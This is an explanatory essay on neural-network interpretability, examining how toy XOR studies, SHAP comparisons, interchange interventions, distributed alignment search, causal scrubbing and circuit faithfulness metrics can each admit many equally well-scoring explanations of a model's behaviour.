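Researchers can list every circuit that might explain a very small neural network's behaviour and count how many fit. In a toy study posted on an online forum in 2026, researchers did this for networks trained to compute XOR. The study covers only a few tiny networks and was not reviewed by a journal, so it can show that a problem exists but not how common it is in large models.

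The first network had two layers of two neurons each between its inputs and its output. The researchers read a positive output as 1 and a negative output as 0. They then listed all the network's subcircuits, each of which keeps some of the neurons and connections and deletes the rest.

Several subcircuits gave the right answer on all four inputs, as the whole network did. In many pairs of these subcircuits, neither contained the other, so they were not just larger and smaller versions of one circuit. Even with the same neurons, several sets of connections worked. To keep the later comparisons manageable, the researchers used only the version with the most connections for each set of neurons.

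They next added small random amounts to the inputs. All the subcircuits began to disagree with the network, but this didn't clearly show which was best. Of the two best, one seemed to follow the network's scores more closely around the input (0, 0), while the other agreed with the network more often on the final 0 or 1, so choosing between them on this test would require choosing an observable first. The researchers also tried inputs far from those used in training, such as (0, 10) in place of (0, 1), for which the answer should still be 1. These didn't clearly separate the two subcircuits either.

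That network had learned from inputs with added random noise (standard deviation 0.2). When the researchers trained another network with almost no noise (0.001), its subcircuits differed more, but their ranking depended on the test. One coped better with noise, while another did better on unfamiliar inputs. On some noisy inputs, a few subcircuits computed XOR more accurately than the whole network. That doesn't make them better explanations, because an explanation of the network should also reproduce its mistakes.

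Training without noise determines the network's behaviour only at the four inputs. For example, the formula a + b − 2ab + ka(1 − a) gives the right answer on all four inputs for every value of k, because a(1 − a) is zero whenever a is 0 or 1. But at a = 0.5 and b = 0 it gives 0.5 + k/4, which can be any number depending on k. Training with noise also constrains the network's behaviour around the four inputs. The researchers suggest that behavioural tests of subcircuits are more reliable when the network follows the true rule closely, but they treat this as a pattern seen in a toy example.

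The XOR subcircuits agree on four inputs and differ elsewhere, so a precise enough test could tell them apart. Such a test could not separate Werndl's descriptions, which give the same probabilities for everything the observer can record. But each subcircuit also differs from the whole network somewhere, and we would have to decide which differences matter. There may also be no single right subcircuit, because the network might contain two overlapping parts, each sufficient for XOR, and use both. Researchers can investigate that by changing values inside the network, though Méloux and others have found that several explanations can survive such tests too.

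### Equal predictions, different reasons

Models that people use to make decisions can also agree on an answer while a standard explanation method gives different reasons for it. In the preprint *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana B (2026) measured how often this happens on 24 datasets from fields such as medicine, finance and criminal justice. The study compared logistic regression, which adds up weighted features to estimate a probability, with four kinds of model built from decision trees.

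For each case, a method called SHAP divided the credit for the model's output among the input features. A feature's credit is how much revealing it changes the expected output, averaged over every possible order of revealing the features one at a time. The study kept only the test cases on which all five models gave the same label, about 68% of the total. For every pair of models, it then measured the correlation between their SHAP rankings of the features, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. It counted a correlation below 0.5 as substantial disagreement.

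Of 93,510 comparisons, 35.4% fell below that line. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree models and 0.42 between a tree model and logistic regression. In 76.8% of comparisons, the two models differed in at least one of their top three features. Even when a tree model and logistic regression both labelled a defendant high-risk, the explanation would depend on which model the court used. For these defendants, prior convictions received the most credit in the tree model (38%), while age received the most in logistic regression (42%).

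Thackshanaramana B concludes that the type of model drives the disagreement. The main support is an experiment in which two versions of the tree model XGBoost, trained on the same data with different random seeds, had a correlation of exactly 1, while XGBoost and logistic regression averaged 0.37. But according to the paper, the models used default settings, under which XGBoost makes no random choices, so the experiment probably compared a model with a copy of itself. In a separate comparison, pairs of neural networks disagreed substantially 34.4% of the time, not far below the 40% to 49% for pairs of different types. Thackshanaramana B acknowledges that this result complicates the account.

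The study also doesn't show that models with identical behaviour can have different explanations, because two models "agree" here if they give the same yes or no answer, even if one puts a defendant's risk at 51% and the other at 99%. SHAP's credits depend on these scores and on the model's outputs for other combinations of features, including some that may not occur in the data.

Suppose one lending model approves everyone with a high income and another approves everyone with large savings. If every applicant on record has both or neither, the two models make the same decisions, but SHAP can give all the credit to income in one and to savings in the other. The models would disagree about an applicant with a high income and no savings. If two models returned the same score for every input, SHAP would give them the same credits, provided it used the same calculation and background data. (The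 study used one version of SHAP for trees and another for logistic regression, which may account for some of the disagreement.) For the same reason, SHAP can't distinguish two programs that compute the same function by different procedures.

### Do we need more than matching behaviour?

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that accepting a theory commits us only to believing that it is "empirically adequate", meaning that what it implies about observable things is true, including events that nobody records. His example is Newton's physics, which predicts the same motions whether the solar system is at rest in absolute space or moving through it at a constant speed. A physicist can use the theory without believing either claim about the solar system.

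If the domain is only the four XOR inputs, every successful subcircuit is adequate in this sense. Van Fraassen's approach would let us use any of them without believing that the network works that way. That is reasonable, but it means accepting that matching behaviour doesn't show which explanation is right. If the domain includes noisy inputs, none of the subcircuits matches the network exactly. Van Fraassen's reasons for caution also apply less well here. He had in mind things like electrons, which nobody can perceive without instruments, whereas anyone can work out the values inside the XOR network with pencil and paper. To be right about everything we can check in the network, an account would have to be right about those values as well as the outputs.

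A pragmatist might ask only whether an explanation helps us predict and control the system. Any of the successful subcircuits will predict the network's answers on the four inputs, but control is harder. Suppose subcircuits A and B each compute XOR on their own, and A contains a neuron that B lacks. An engineer who thinks A is the mechanism would expect the network to fail without that neuron, but if she strips the network down to B, it still gets all four answers right. Similarly, the two theories of the late bus in the commuter's town predict the delays equally well, but only one supports building a bus lane. So if control matters, a pragmatist also needs to know what would happen if someone changed the system, and the system's ordinary behaviour may not show that.

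Another reply is to choose the simplest explanation that fits. This easily rules out Block's list, with its 10⁷⁵⁰ conversations, and Werndl's cheat, in which every state contains an infinite sequence. Simplicity was less helpful for XOR. The researchers considered keeping the subcircuit with the fewest connections, but some had the same number of connections in different arrangements, and there was no obvious way to rank subcircuits built from different neurons. Counting neurons instead of connections might also rank them differently.

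Even if one subcircuit were clearly the simplest, we would need a reason to think that the network works that way. Scientists who fit curves to noisy data have a reason to prefer simple ones, because a curve with fewer adjustable numbers is less likely to fit the noise and so often predicts new data better. That reason doesn't apply to the XOR subcircuits, because they were made by deleting parts of a trained network, not by fitting each one to data. Training rewarded the network for correct answers and not for using few connections, so it may use more connections than it needs. The smallest subcircuit may be the easiest to study, but its size isn't evidence that the network relies on it.

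## Do interventions on the inner workings settle which explanation is right?

The direct way to find out what a network relies on is to change something inside it and see what happens. If a neuron holds a running total, then giving it a different total should change the output by a predictable amount. An explanation can correctly predict every output of the unaltered network and still fail this test.

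### Moving a value from one run to another

Causal abstraction turns this idea into a definition. It treats both the system and the explanation as sets of variables, each of which depends on earlier ones. The system's variables may be thousands of activations (the numbers that neurons pass on), while the explanation has only a few variables, such as "the total so far". A researcher first chooses a mapping, which specifies the parts of the system that stand for each variable of the explanation and how to translate their values. She then sets part of the system to a new value and the matching variable of the explanation to the translated value. She lets both the system and the explanation run on and compares the results. The explanation is a causal abstraction of the system if the results match for every such intervention.

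It is often hard to know which activation would represent "the total is 9". Atticus Geiger and his collaborators at Stanford avoided this problem with the interchange intervention, which replaces an activation with one from another run of the same system.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the explanation is that it computes (a + b) + c, with one neuron holding a + b. On the base input (1, 2, 3), the network returns 6. On the source input (4, 5, 6), the neuron should hold 4 + 5 = 9. The researcher runs the network on the base input again but gives the neuron the value it had on the source input. If the explanation is right, the network adds 9 to c = 3 and returns 12. If the neuron has no effect, the output stays at 6.

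A result of 12 doesn't confirm the explanation, though. Suppose the network computes a + (b + c) instead, and the neuron holds b + c. On the source input it holds 11, and adding the base input's a gives 1 + 11 = 12. Both explanations predict 12 because a and c are both 3 higher in the source than in the base. With (4, 5, 9) as the source, the network would return 12 if the neuron held a + b and 15 if it held b + c.

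### The score is an average over chosen interventions

Researchers usually report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions after which the system and the explanation give the same output. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, define it as an average over every pair of base and source inputs. This is pointwise agreement again, with interventions in place of inputs, and averaged like the mean squared error. (Causal scrubbing, a related method, compares average outputs instead, so errors in opposite directions can cancel.)

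Anyone using the score therefore still has to choose a domain. If a, b and c are digits from 0 to 9, there are a million pairs of base and source inputs. A neuron that holds b + c passes the test for a + b whenever a and c change by the same amount between base and source, which happens in 6.7% of pairs. Over all pairs, the wrong explanation, that the neuron holds a + b, scores 0.067 and clearly fails. But it would score a perfect 1 if the researcher made every source input by adding the same number to all three digits of the base input, as in the example above.

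What an intervention test can settle also depends on what it measures. On the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Erik and his co-writers compared several such tests. They point out that a perfect score doesn't establish a causal abstraction, because the score covers only final outputs, while the full definition also requires the variables in between to match. An explanation can therefore score perfectly even if it includes steps that the system never performs, as long as those steps don't affect the output.

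Changing one variable at a time can also hide mistakes. In an example modelled on one of theirs, a system has five parts that each check whether x is between 5 and 10, and it returns the majority answer. According to the explanation, two parts check only whether x is at least 5, two check only whether it is at most 10, one checks both, and the system returns yes if at least four parts return yes. Replacing the value of any one part never changes the output of the system or of the explanation. But if x is 7 and we give the two parts that supposedly check the lower limit their values from x = 1, the system still returns yes, by three votes to two, while the explanation returns no. Later versions of the interchange method catch this error because they change several variables at once.

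With interventions, we can also choose between one-step tests, which check only the immediate effect of a change, and free running, which follows the change all the way to the output. Erik gives the example of a double pendulum, which is chaotic. The system is a 64-bit simulation of the pendulum, and the explanation is the same calculation in 32 bits. The explanation is almost perfect step by step, but completely wrong if we compare only the final states of a long run.

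### Thousands of explanations for a tiny network

Méloux and his co-authors wanted to know whether tests like these rule out all but one explanation. They trained networks to compute simple logical functions such as XOR, and kept the networks small so that they could list the candidate explanations. Each explanation had to give an algorithm and its location in the network. They called two explanations incompatible if they addressed the same behaviour and simplified it in the same way, but gave different algorithms or different locations for the same algorithm.

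Researchers commonly look for such an explanation in two ways. In the "where-then-what" strategy, they look for a circuit that reproduces the behaviour on its own and then work out what its parts do. Méloux and colleagues listed the circuits, kept those that were right on all the XOR test data, and labelled each neuron with a logic gate that fitted its activations. In the "what-then-where" strategy, researchers start with an algorithm and search the network for neurons that could hold its variables. For this strategy, Méloux and colleagues required a perfect interchange score.

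Their main example was an XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons. It contained 85 circuits that worked perfectly on their own, with an average of 535.8 consistent labellings each, or 45,543 in all. For the other strategy, they tried only two algorithms by hand. Both fitted, with a combined 159 perfect mappings onto the network.

One neuron can have several labels because a researcher has to decide which activations count as 0 and which as 1. In another of their XOR networks, a neuron acts as a NAND gate (0 only when both inputs are 1) if the dividing line is at −0.003, and as a NOR gate (1 only when both inputs are 0) if the line is at 0.321. The label changes because the neuron's activation when exactly one input is 1 lies between the two lines.

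Some of these explanations differ only in their labels. For that second network, Méloux and colleagues tested all 56 XOR formulas up to a certain length and found four that fitted, with twelve mappings. One formula is "at least one input is 1, and not both". Another is "not (both or neither)". Both use the same neurons, but a neuron that means "at least one" in the first formula means "neither" in the second, so they are the same algorithm with the labels 0 and 1 swapped. Other differences are harder to dismiss. For example, either of two neurons could hold "at least one" in the first formula, and both choices had a perfect score.

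Larger networks had many more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks where the search found nothing. No network had exactly one labelled circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect mapping. The circuit counts are minimums, because the search skipped circuits that kept most of the network.

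Changing the training reduced the number of explanations only in some cases. Networks that learned several functions at once had fewer explanations per function, at least up to four functions, as the researchers had expected because such networks have less spare capacity. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of working circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the number of labellings per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400, so the total number of explanations rose.

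They also trained a network with two layers of 128 neurons to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They couldn't list all its circuits, so they searched only its last few layers, which had three neurons each, and found 3,209 circuits that worked. Any working circuit in the earlier layers could continue into any of these, so the whole network has either no working circuit or at least 3,209. The search covered only a tiny part at the end of the network, which limits what the result shows about large networks.

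The XOR tests also had only four possible inputs, which give 16 pairs of base and source. In four of those pairs the base and source are the same, so the intervention changes nothing. A larger domain would rule out some explanations, just as the million pairs of digits ruled out b + c. Méloux and colleagues accept that toy networks differ greatly from language models, but reply that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale has to show why.

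Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could stop expecting a unique explanation and ask only for prediction and control. They cite a dispute over interventions that may work by activating a "dormant" pathway, one that the network does not ordinarily use. Critics said the resulting explanations misrepresent the mechanism, and defenders replied that the explanations still let researchers predict and manipulate the network. That reply will not satisfy people who want to understand the mechanism. For them, Méloux and colleagues recommend stricter criteria, under which an explanation must account for all the network's internal states and give a causal reason for leaving anything out. They also suggest requiring an explanation to pass several different kinds of test, but doubt that choosing the smallest circuit would help. They allow that there may be no unique answer, as with the Lagrangian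 and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

### Breaking the tie between XOR subcircuits

In the toy study described earlier, the researchers could not tell from ordinary inputs which of two XOR subcircuits, numbered 34 and 44, was the better explanation. They then changed values inside the network. Because each subcircuit is part of the network, they could make the same change to the same neuron in the subcircuit and in the full network. They note that this pairing is natural but not necessarily correct.

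When neurons inside the subcircuits were changed to other values within their normal range, subcircuit 34 followed the network slightly more closely than subcircuit 44 did. With values far outside that range, most subcircuits passed, probably because the neurons use tanh, which squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. Tanh turns 3 into 0.995 and 10 into almost exactly 1, so at extreme values even very different subcircuits give the same output.

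They also changed neurons that the subcircuits leave out. If a subcircuit is the whole mechanism, this should not affect the network's answers. Setting these neurons to values in the normal range had little effect, but extreme values made every subcircuit fail. The researchers concluded that circuits are not fully isolated from the rest of the network, and warned that even a computing error outside a circuit might change the behaviour the circuit is supposed to explain.

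The extreme values are weak evidence of this. A neuron outside the subcircuit can have connections that lead to the output, so a large enough value may override everything else even if the neuron does nothing important in ordinary use. Rounding errors are usually tiny, and small changes outside the subcircuits did little harm. If the explanation only has to cover ordinary operation, it doesn't have to account for the failures at extreme values. Those failures matter much more to an engineer who plans to edit neurons outside the subcircuit.

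The difference between 34 and 44 was still small, so the researchers tried moving many values at once. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a later post on the same project, describes running the network on a "clean" input and a different, "corrupted" one. The researchers then moved the values of the whole subcircuit, or of everything outside it, from one run to the other and checked whether the network gave the clean output.

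| Score | Values moved | What should happen if the subcircuit is the whole mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Clean subcircuit into the corrupted run | The clean output returns |
| Necessity | Corrupted subcircuit into the clean run | The clean output disappears |
| Completeness | Clean surroundings into the corrupted run | The clean output does not return |
| Independence | Corrupted surroundings into the clean run | The clean output remains |

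Several subcircuits tied with perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity. Testing the neurons that the explanation leaves out broke the tie, because only subcircuit 34 came top for completeness and independence. Sufficiency and independence can differ even though both tests combine a clean subcircuit with corrupted surroundings. This is probably because only the moved values stay fixed, while the network recalculates the others. In the independence test, corrupted neurons outside the subcircuit can therefore affect later neurons inside it.

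The versions of subcircuit 34 that differ only in their connections all had the same scores. This may be unavoidable, because the tests change the values of neurons but never the connections. The researchers then examined the network's weights, the numerical strengths of its connections.

### A mapping that does the algorithm's work

In these XOR tests, each variable had its own neuron or group of neurons. Trained networks often spread a variable over neurons that also carry other information. Suppose one neuron of the adding network holds (a + b) + c and another holds (a + b) − c. Neither holds a + b alone, but half their sum is a + b, and half their difference is c. On (1, 2, 3) the neurons hold 6 and 0, so a + b = 3 and c = 3. If we replace a + b with 9, its value on (4, 5, 6), keep c = 3 and convert back, the neurons hold 12 and 6. The first neuron then gives the predicted total of 12.

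Distributed alignment search, another method from Geiger's group, finds such conversions automatically by adjusting a reversible conversion until interventions produce the outputs that the explanation predicts. The conversion is usually linear, so each new quantity is a weighted sum of activations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without it, the test can no longer reject any algorithm that solves the task. For any such algorithm and any network that also solves the task, some reversible conversion gives a perfect interchange score. The proof makes four further assumptions, which they consider reasonable:

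- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always put each layer into different states, so no layer loses information about the input.
- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to match the order of the algorithm's steps.

If every input puts a layer into a different state, a complicated enough conversion can identify the input from the state, calculate the value of the algorithm's variable, and store it as a separate quantity. After an intervention, it can convert back to a state that makes the network produce the output the algorithm predicts. The conversion is then carrying out the algorithm, much as Block's programmers did the thinking for his machine.

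The theorem shows that such a conversion exists but not that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train one. They first used a small network that receives two pairs of items and returns yes if both pairs match or neither does. With linear conversions, the score for an algorithm that checks each pair separately fell sharply in the third layer, which might suggest that the results of those checks sit in the earlier layers. With non-linear conversions, the score was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer gave evidence of where those results sit. The most complex conversion scored over 80% even on an untrained network with random settings.

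They then tested Pythia language models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters (adjustable settings), on indirect object identification, the task with Mary, John and the necklace. The algorithm checks whether the two names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA and picks the answer from that. A non-linear conversion reached a perfect score for models of every size with random settings, on examples not used to train the conversion. The two smallest models never learn the task, but the algorithm could still be aligned with them, less well after training than before. A high score can't show that a model uses an algorithm if a model that can't do the task also gets one.

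Training didn't always find the conversion that the theorem guarantees. One algorithm for the task with pairs copies the first item and then works out the answer in a single step. Its score stayed around 50% with every type of conversion. Sutter and colleagues attributed this to the limited capacity of their conversions, since the network seemed to hold the information.

### Which mappings should count?

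If complicated mappings make the test trivial, we can allow only simple ones, but then we need a reason to think that simple mappings describe the network correctly. Requiring each variable to match its own set of neurons would be justified if networks stored concepts that way. Some neurons have a clear meaning, but others respond to several unrelated things, so this requirement would reject some true explanations.

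Linear mappings have more support. Many methods for finding or removing concepts in networks assume that networks store information in weighted sums of activations. Another reason to favour linear mappings is that a typical layer starts by taking weighted sums of the previous layer's activations, so it can use information in that form directly. But Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that networks store some concepts non-linearly, and a linear mapping would miss those.

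A linear restriction doesn't guarantee a unique explanation either. Suppose one layer of the adding network holds only copies of a, b and c. We can convert them to a + b, a − b and c, which are 3, −1 and 3 for the base input (1, 2, 3). If we replace the first value with 9, the value of a + b for the source input, and convert back, the layer holds 4, 5 and 3, which add up to 12. This works for every pair of inputs, so the layer gets a perfect score for holding a + b even though the network hasn't added anything yet. A similar conversion gives it a perfect score for b + c. Apart from a change of scale, the usual version of distributed alignment search allows both conversions.

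Another option is to report how complex a mapping has to be to score well. For the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, a mapping with eight layers scored almost perfectly at every stage of training. As training went on, mappings with one or two layers also reached a perfect score, and linear ones came close only in the fully trained model. This change is better evidence of what the model learned than one high score is. Comparing a trained network with a random one would provide similar evidence.

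It is still unclear how much extra complexity a better score can justify. Researchers faced the same problem with probes, which are small programs trained to read a variable from a network's activations, because a powerful probe may memorise the answers. They tried penalising probes for complexity and checking how much a probe could memorise, but according to Sutter and colleagues, researchers never settled the matter. Requiring a mapping to work on new inputs would rule out pure memorisation. But the mappings for the random language models passed such a test, so the new inputs would probably have to differ more from the training examples.

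Restricting the mapping also leaves open how detailed the explanation should be. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) treat an interpretation as a simpler causal account of how a model works. They prove that if any level of detail is allowed, any two models with the same outputs share an interpretation. At the coarsest level, each model is a single step from input to output, so their interpretations are identical.

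Unrestricted mappings cause the same problem at finer levels. If each of two models has at least one part that does nothing, a reversible mapping can translate all the internal values of one into the other by packing them into the unused part. For example, we can pack 0.123 and 0.456 into one number, 0.142536, by alternating their digits, and we can recover both numbers from it. Sun and Toneva therefore argue that interpretations can be compared only at a fixed level of abstraction and with a limited set of mappings.

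One proposal is that two interpretations are equivalent if any model that implements one also implements the other. To estimate whether two models' interpretations are equivalent without interpreting either model, researchers make variants of each model by altering parts that don't matter for the task. They then check whether a model's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model, allowing for linear conversions. The equivalence score is near 1 if the other model is closer about half the time, and 0 if the model's own variant is always closer.

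They tested this on models that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs for the task, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 models from each. Pairs of models from the same program had high scores, while pairs of one sorting and one counting model averaged 0.01. For indirect object identification, pairs of models averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 across the two. Earlier researchers who examined the circuits by hand also found that the two families solve this task differently.

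This method can show that two models work alike without showing how they work. It also depends on which changes the researcher treats as leaving an interpretation the same, and that choice determines the level of abstraction. The four sorting programs, for example, had an average score of 0.43 when compared with one another. Someone who only wants to know whether a model sorts or counts could treat them as one explanation, but someone who wants to know what it does after sorting would need to distinguish them.

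## How far do faithfulness scores depend on how they are computed?

Sun and Toneva's equivalence scores depend on which changes a researcher treats as harmless. Anyone who turns an intervention experiment into a single number has to make similar choices. Several groups have made these choices differently when scoring the same circuits in language models, and got very different results.

### Causal scrubbing

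Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes one of the stricter tests, which starts with a hypothesis about what each part of a network computes. In a simple example, the input contains three numbers. The hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first number is above 3, part B checks whether the second is, and part D checks whether at least one of them is. Under this hypothesis, the third number and part C don't affect the output.

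If this hypothesis is right, many activations are interchangeable. The first number is above 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so A's activation on one input should work just as well on the other. C's activation could come from any input. Causal scrubbing makes as many of these replacements as the hypothesis allows. It works backwards from the output. For each part that matters, it picks a random input that agrees with the original on whatever that part should compute, then does the same for the parts that feed into it.

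The researcher then compares the average loss (a measure of how bad the predictions are) before and after scrubbing. Redwood Research reported the result as a percentage, where 100% means that scrubbing leaves the average loss unchanged and 0% means that the loss is as high as when the correct answers are randomly shuffled.

One of their test cases was a small network that decides whether a string of brackets balances. They thought that three of its attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, were mainly responsible for its decisions. Two would check that the string starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The third would check that no bracket closes before it opens. The hypothesis scored 88% when they added a claim about where the pair gets its information, 84% when they instead added a claim about the third head's information,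 and 72% when they added both.

The score fell because a more detailed hypothesis allows more replacements. A hypothesis that everything in the network matters allows none, so it would score 100% without explaining anything. A high score is therefore impressive only if the hypothesis allows many replacements.

They also tested "induction heads", which help a language model continue repeated text. If "A B" has appeared before and the model reads "A" again, these heads make it more likely to predict "B". A simple account of how they do this scored 35%. The score rose to 86% after the researchers revised the account to let the heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one and draw on more sources of information. One of the developers of causal scrubbing later wrote that the method's main contribution was negative results like the 35%. He thought few people adopted it partly because "it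 makes your explanations look bad", and he believed the explanations deserved to look bad.

### Errors that cancel

Comparing average losses can also make an explanation look better than it is. Suppose a network has a loss of 1.0 on each of two inputs, and the scrubbed network has losses of 0.5 and 1.5. Both averages are 1.0, so the hypothesis scores 100% even though it is wrong about both inputs.

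Redwood Research describes how errors in a hypothesis might offset each other in a real network. A network may use a rule of thumb that sometimes fails, and other parts that suppress it. On inputs where the rule works, the suppressing parts only hurt performance. A hypothesis that ignores them makes the network look better on those inputs, which can hide the damage from whatever else the hypothesis leaves out.

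Comparing the losses input by input would expose the problem, since the average gap in the example is 0.5. But this takes more computation, because scrubbing picks replacements at random and the loss on any one input varies from run to run. With 1,000 inputs, one run of each may be enough to estimate the overall average. Estimating the average for each input, with 100 runs per input, takes 100,000 runs. With fewer runs, some of the measured gap will be chance variation, and even a correct hypothesis will appear to make errors.

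Comparing averages also has a principled justification. An untrained network's errors follow no useful pattern, and the hypothesis that its outputs are unrelated to the correct answers fully accounts for its average loss. To pass an input-by-input test, an explanation would also have to account for every accidental error. We can ignore those errors when asking why a network performs as well as it does overall, but not when relying on the explanation for a particular input.

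A match on a single input is weak evidence about the mechanism, as it was for the corrected copies that Ameisen and colleagues built. According to *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), adding connections that belong to the real mechanism brings the circuit closer to the model overall but may worsen the match on a single input.

### Eighty-seven per cent of what?

Most researchers test circuits with ablation, which is simpler than causal scrubbing. They remove a component's contribution, or replace it with a neutral or random value, and see how the output changes. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identified six choices that such an experiment involves:

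- how finely to divide the network into components;
- whether to ablate whole components, single connections or complete paths from input to output;
- what value to put in place of the original activation;
- whether to do this at every token or only at some positions;
- whether to damage a normal run or repair a corrupted one;
- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it.

They reviewed seven earlier studies, and no two had made all the same choices.

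Miller and colleagues' main example was the published circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2, the task with Mary, John and the necklace. A language model gives each possible next token a raw score called a logit. The original researchers measured how far the correct name's logit exceeded the wrong name's. They replaced each component outside the circuit with its average activation on similar prompts that contained three different names, and found that the circuit alone kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues changed parts of this procedure while keeping the circuit the same.

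| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole components | Much higher |
| Use an activation from another prompt instead of an average | Lower |
| Ablate at every token position, not just those outside the circuit | Lower |
| Calculate the average activation from more prompts | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average the percentages | Much higher |

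Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. A score above 100% means the circuit's output favors the correct name more strongly than the full model's does. The original researchers described their circuit as a set of connections at particular token positions, so ablating connections at those positions is arguably the fairest test of their hypothesis. In that test the median score was well over 100%. Miller and colleagues found that scores for the docstring circuit, and for one for recalling which sport an athlete plays, were similarly sensitive to how they were computed.

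The score depends on whether the leads are averaged before dividing, because a prompt where the full model has a small lead can produce a very large percentage. Suppose the full model's lead is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, while the circuit's lead is 3 and 0.4. The average leads are 2.05 and 1.7, which gives a score of 83%. The percentages for the two prompts are 75% and 400%, which average 237.5%. Averaging the leads first avoids this problem but allows errors to cancel. If the model's lead is 3 on both prompts and the circuit's is 1 and 5, the circuit scores 100%.

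Even under the original procedure, the GPT-2 circuit's faithfulness scores varied widely across individual prompts, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many single prompts, and recommended reporting the worst case as well as the average.

Researchers still average before taking the ratio. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), for example, faithfulness is the circuit's average divided by the full model's, after subtracting from each what remains when everything is ablated. A perfect circuit scores 1. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports an average of 1.01 for circuits of 20 neurons, but adds that a score can exceed 1 when the neurons outside a circuit suppress the answer on balance. Such a circuit reproduces the model's net effect but not its exact probability.

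### When the test decides the right answer

Trying each ablation method on a network whose circuit we already know may not show which method is best. Miller and colleagues tried this with tiny transformers that a compiler had built from short programs. One of them calculates what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. The only information it uses from one of its connections is each token's position, which is the same for every input.

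If we ablate a connection that carries position information by setting it to zero, the network loses that information and fails, so the connection belongs to the circuit. If we instead replace its activation with the one from another input, the position information remains and the network works, so the connection can be left out. Earlier researchers had defined the correct circuit by setting connections to zero but had tested search methods that swapped activations between inputs, so the methods seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to define the circuit and to search for it, and adapted two of the methods to work on connections, all three methods found the circuit perfectly.

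So even complete knowledge of the program doesn't determine which circuit is right, because the choice of ablation partly defines what the circuit has to explain. For the task with Mary and John, setting activations to zero tests for everything the model needs, including whatever signals that a name should come next. Replacing them with averages from similar prompts keeps that signal, so it tests only how the model picks the name.

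Some tests are also easier to pass than others. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) tested its circuits by replacing everything outside them with averages. Its early results suggested that even one of causal scrubbing's conditions was much harder to satisfy. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices together, using software that Miller and colleagues had released, and concluded that evidence from circuits does not hold across defensible methods. It is concerned with explanations that companies might file with a regulator, who would see only the result of the method the company chose.

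### How often the circuit beats the model

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) proposed formal statistical tests to replace judgements about whether a score is high enough. One test checks whether a circuit is equivalent to the full model by running both on the same inputs and counting how often the circuit does better. If they are equally good, the circuit should do better about half the time.

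This is different from checking whether they agree. Suppose the full model has a loss of 1.0 on each of four inputs, and we compare three circuits with it.

| Circuit's losses | Average loss | Share of inputs where it beats the model | Average gap per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.00 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 3.0, 3.0 | 1.95 | 50% | 1.05 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99 | 100% | 0.01 |

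The circuit with losses of 0.99 is by far the closest to the model on every input, but a test that counts wins would reject it, given enough inputs, because it always does slightly better. The circuit with losses of 3.0 would pass, although it is much worse than the model on half the inputs. Counting wins ignores the size of the errors, so it can accept circuits that even a comparison of average losses would reject. (Equal losses don't guarantee equal outputs either, just as two equally accurate classifiers can disagree.)

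Shi and colleagues also tested whether circuits were minimal, meaning they had no unnecessary connections. The docstring circuit passed. For two other published circuits, removing 20% of the connections made little difference to how well they approximated the model. These tests are run on a circuit that has already been found, so they don't show whether another search would have found the same one.

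### Searching again for the same circuit

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) examined how much circuits change when researchers repeat the search. Many search methods measure how much each connection affects the output on individual prompts, average these effects, and keep the connections with the largest average effects.

A connection's effect varies a lot from prompt to prompt. Méloux and colleagues changed each connection in the smallest GPT-2 model in turn and measured the effect exactly. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. Exact measurement is too slow for larger models, so researchers usually estimate the effects from gradients, which describe how the output responds to very small changes. With these estimates, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

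To see what this does to the circuits, they drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts, allowing repeats, and searched for a circuit using each one. They repeated this for three models and three tasks. They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The average was 0.56. At that level of overlap, two circuits of 20 connections each would share about 14.

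Circuits overlapped more when the prompts were newly generated (0.79) or paraphrased (0.80) than when they were redrawn from the original set. This is surprising, since redrawing seems like a smaller change. One possible reason is that a redrawn dataset typically contains only about 63% of the original prompts, with repeats making up the rest, so each search has fewer distinct prompts to use.

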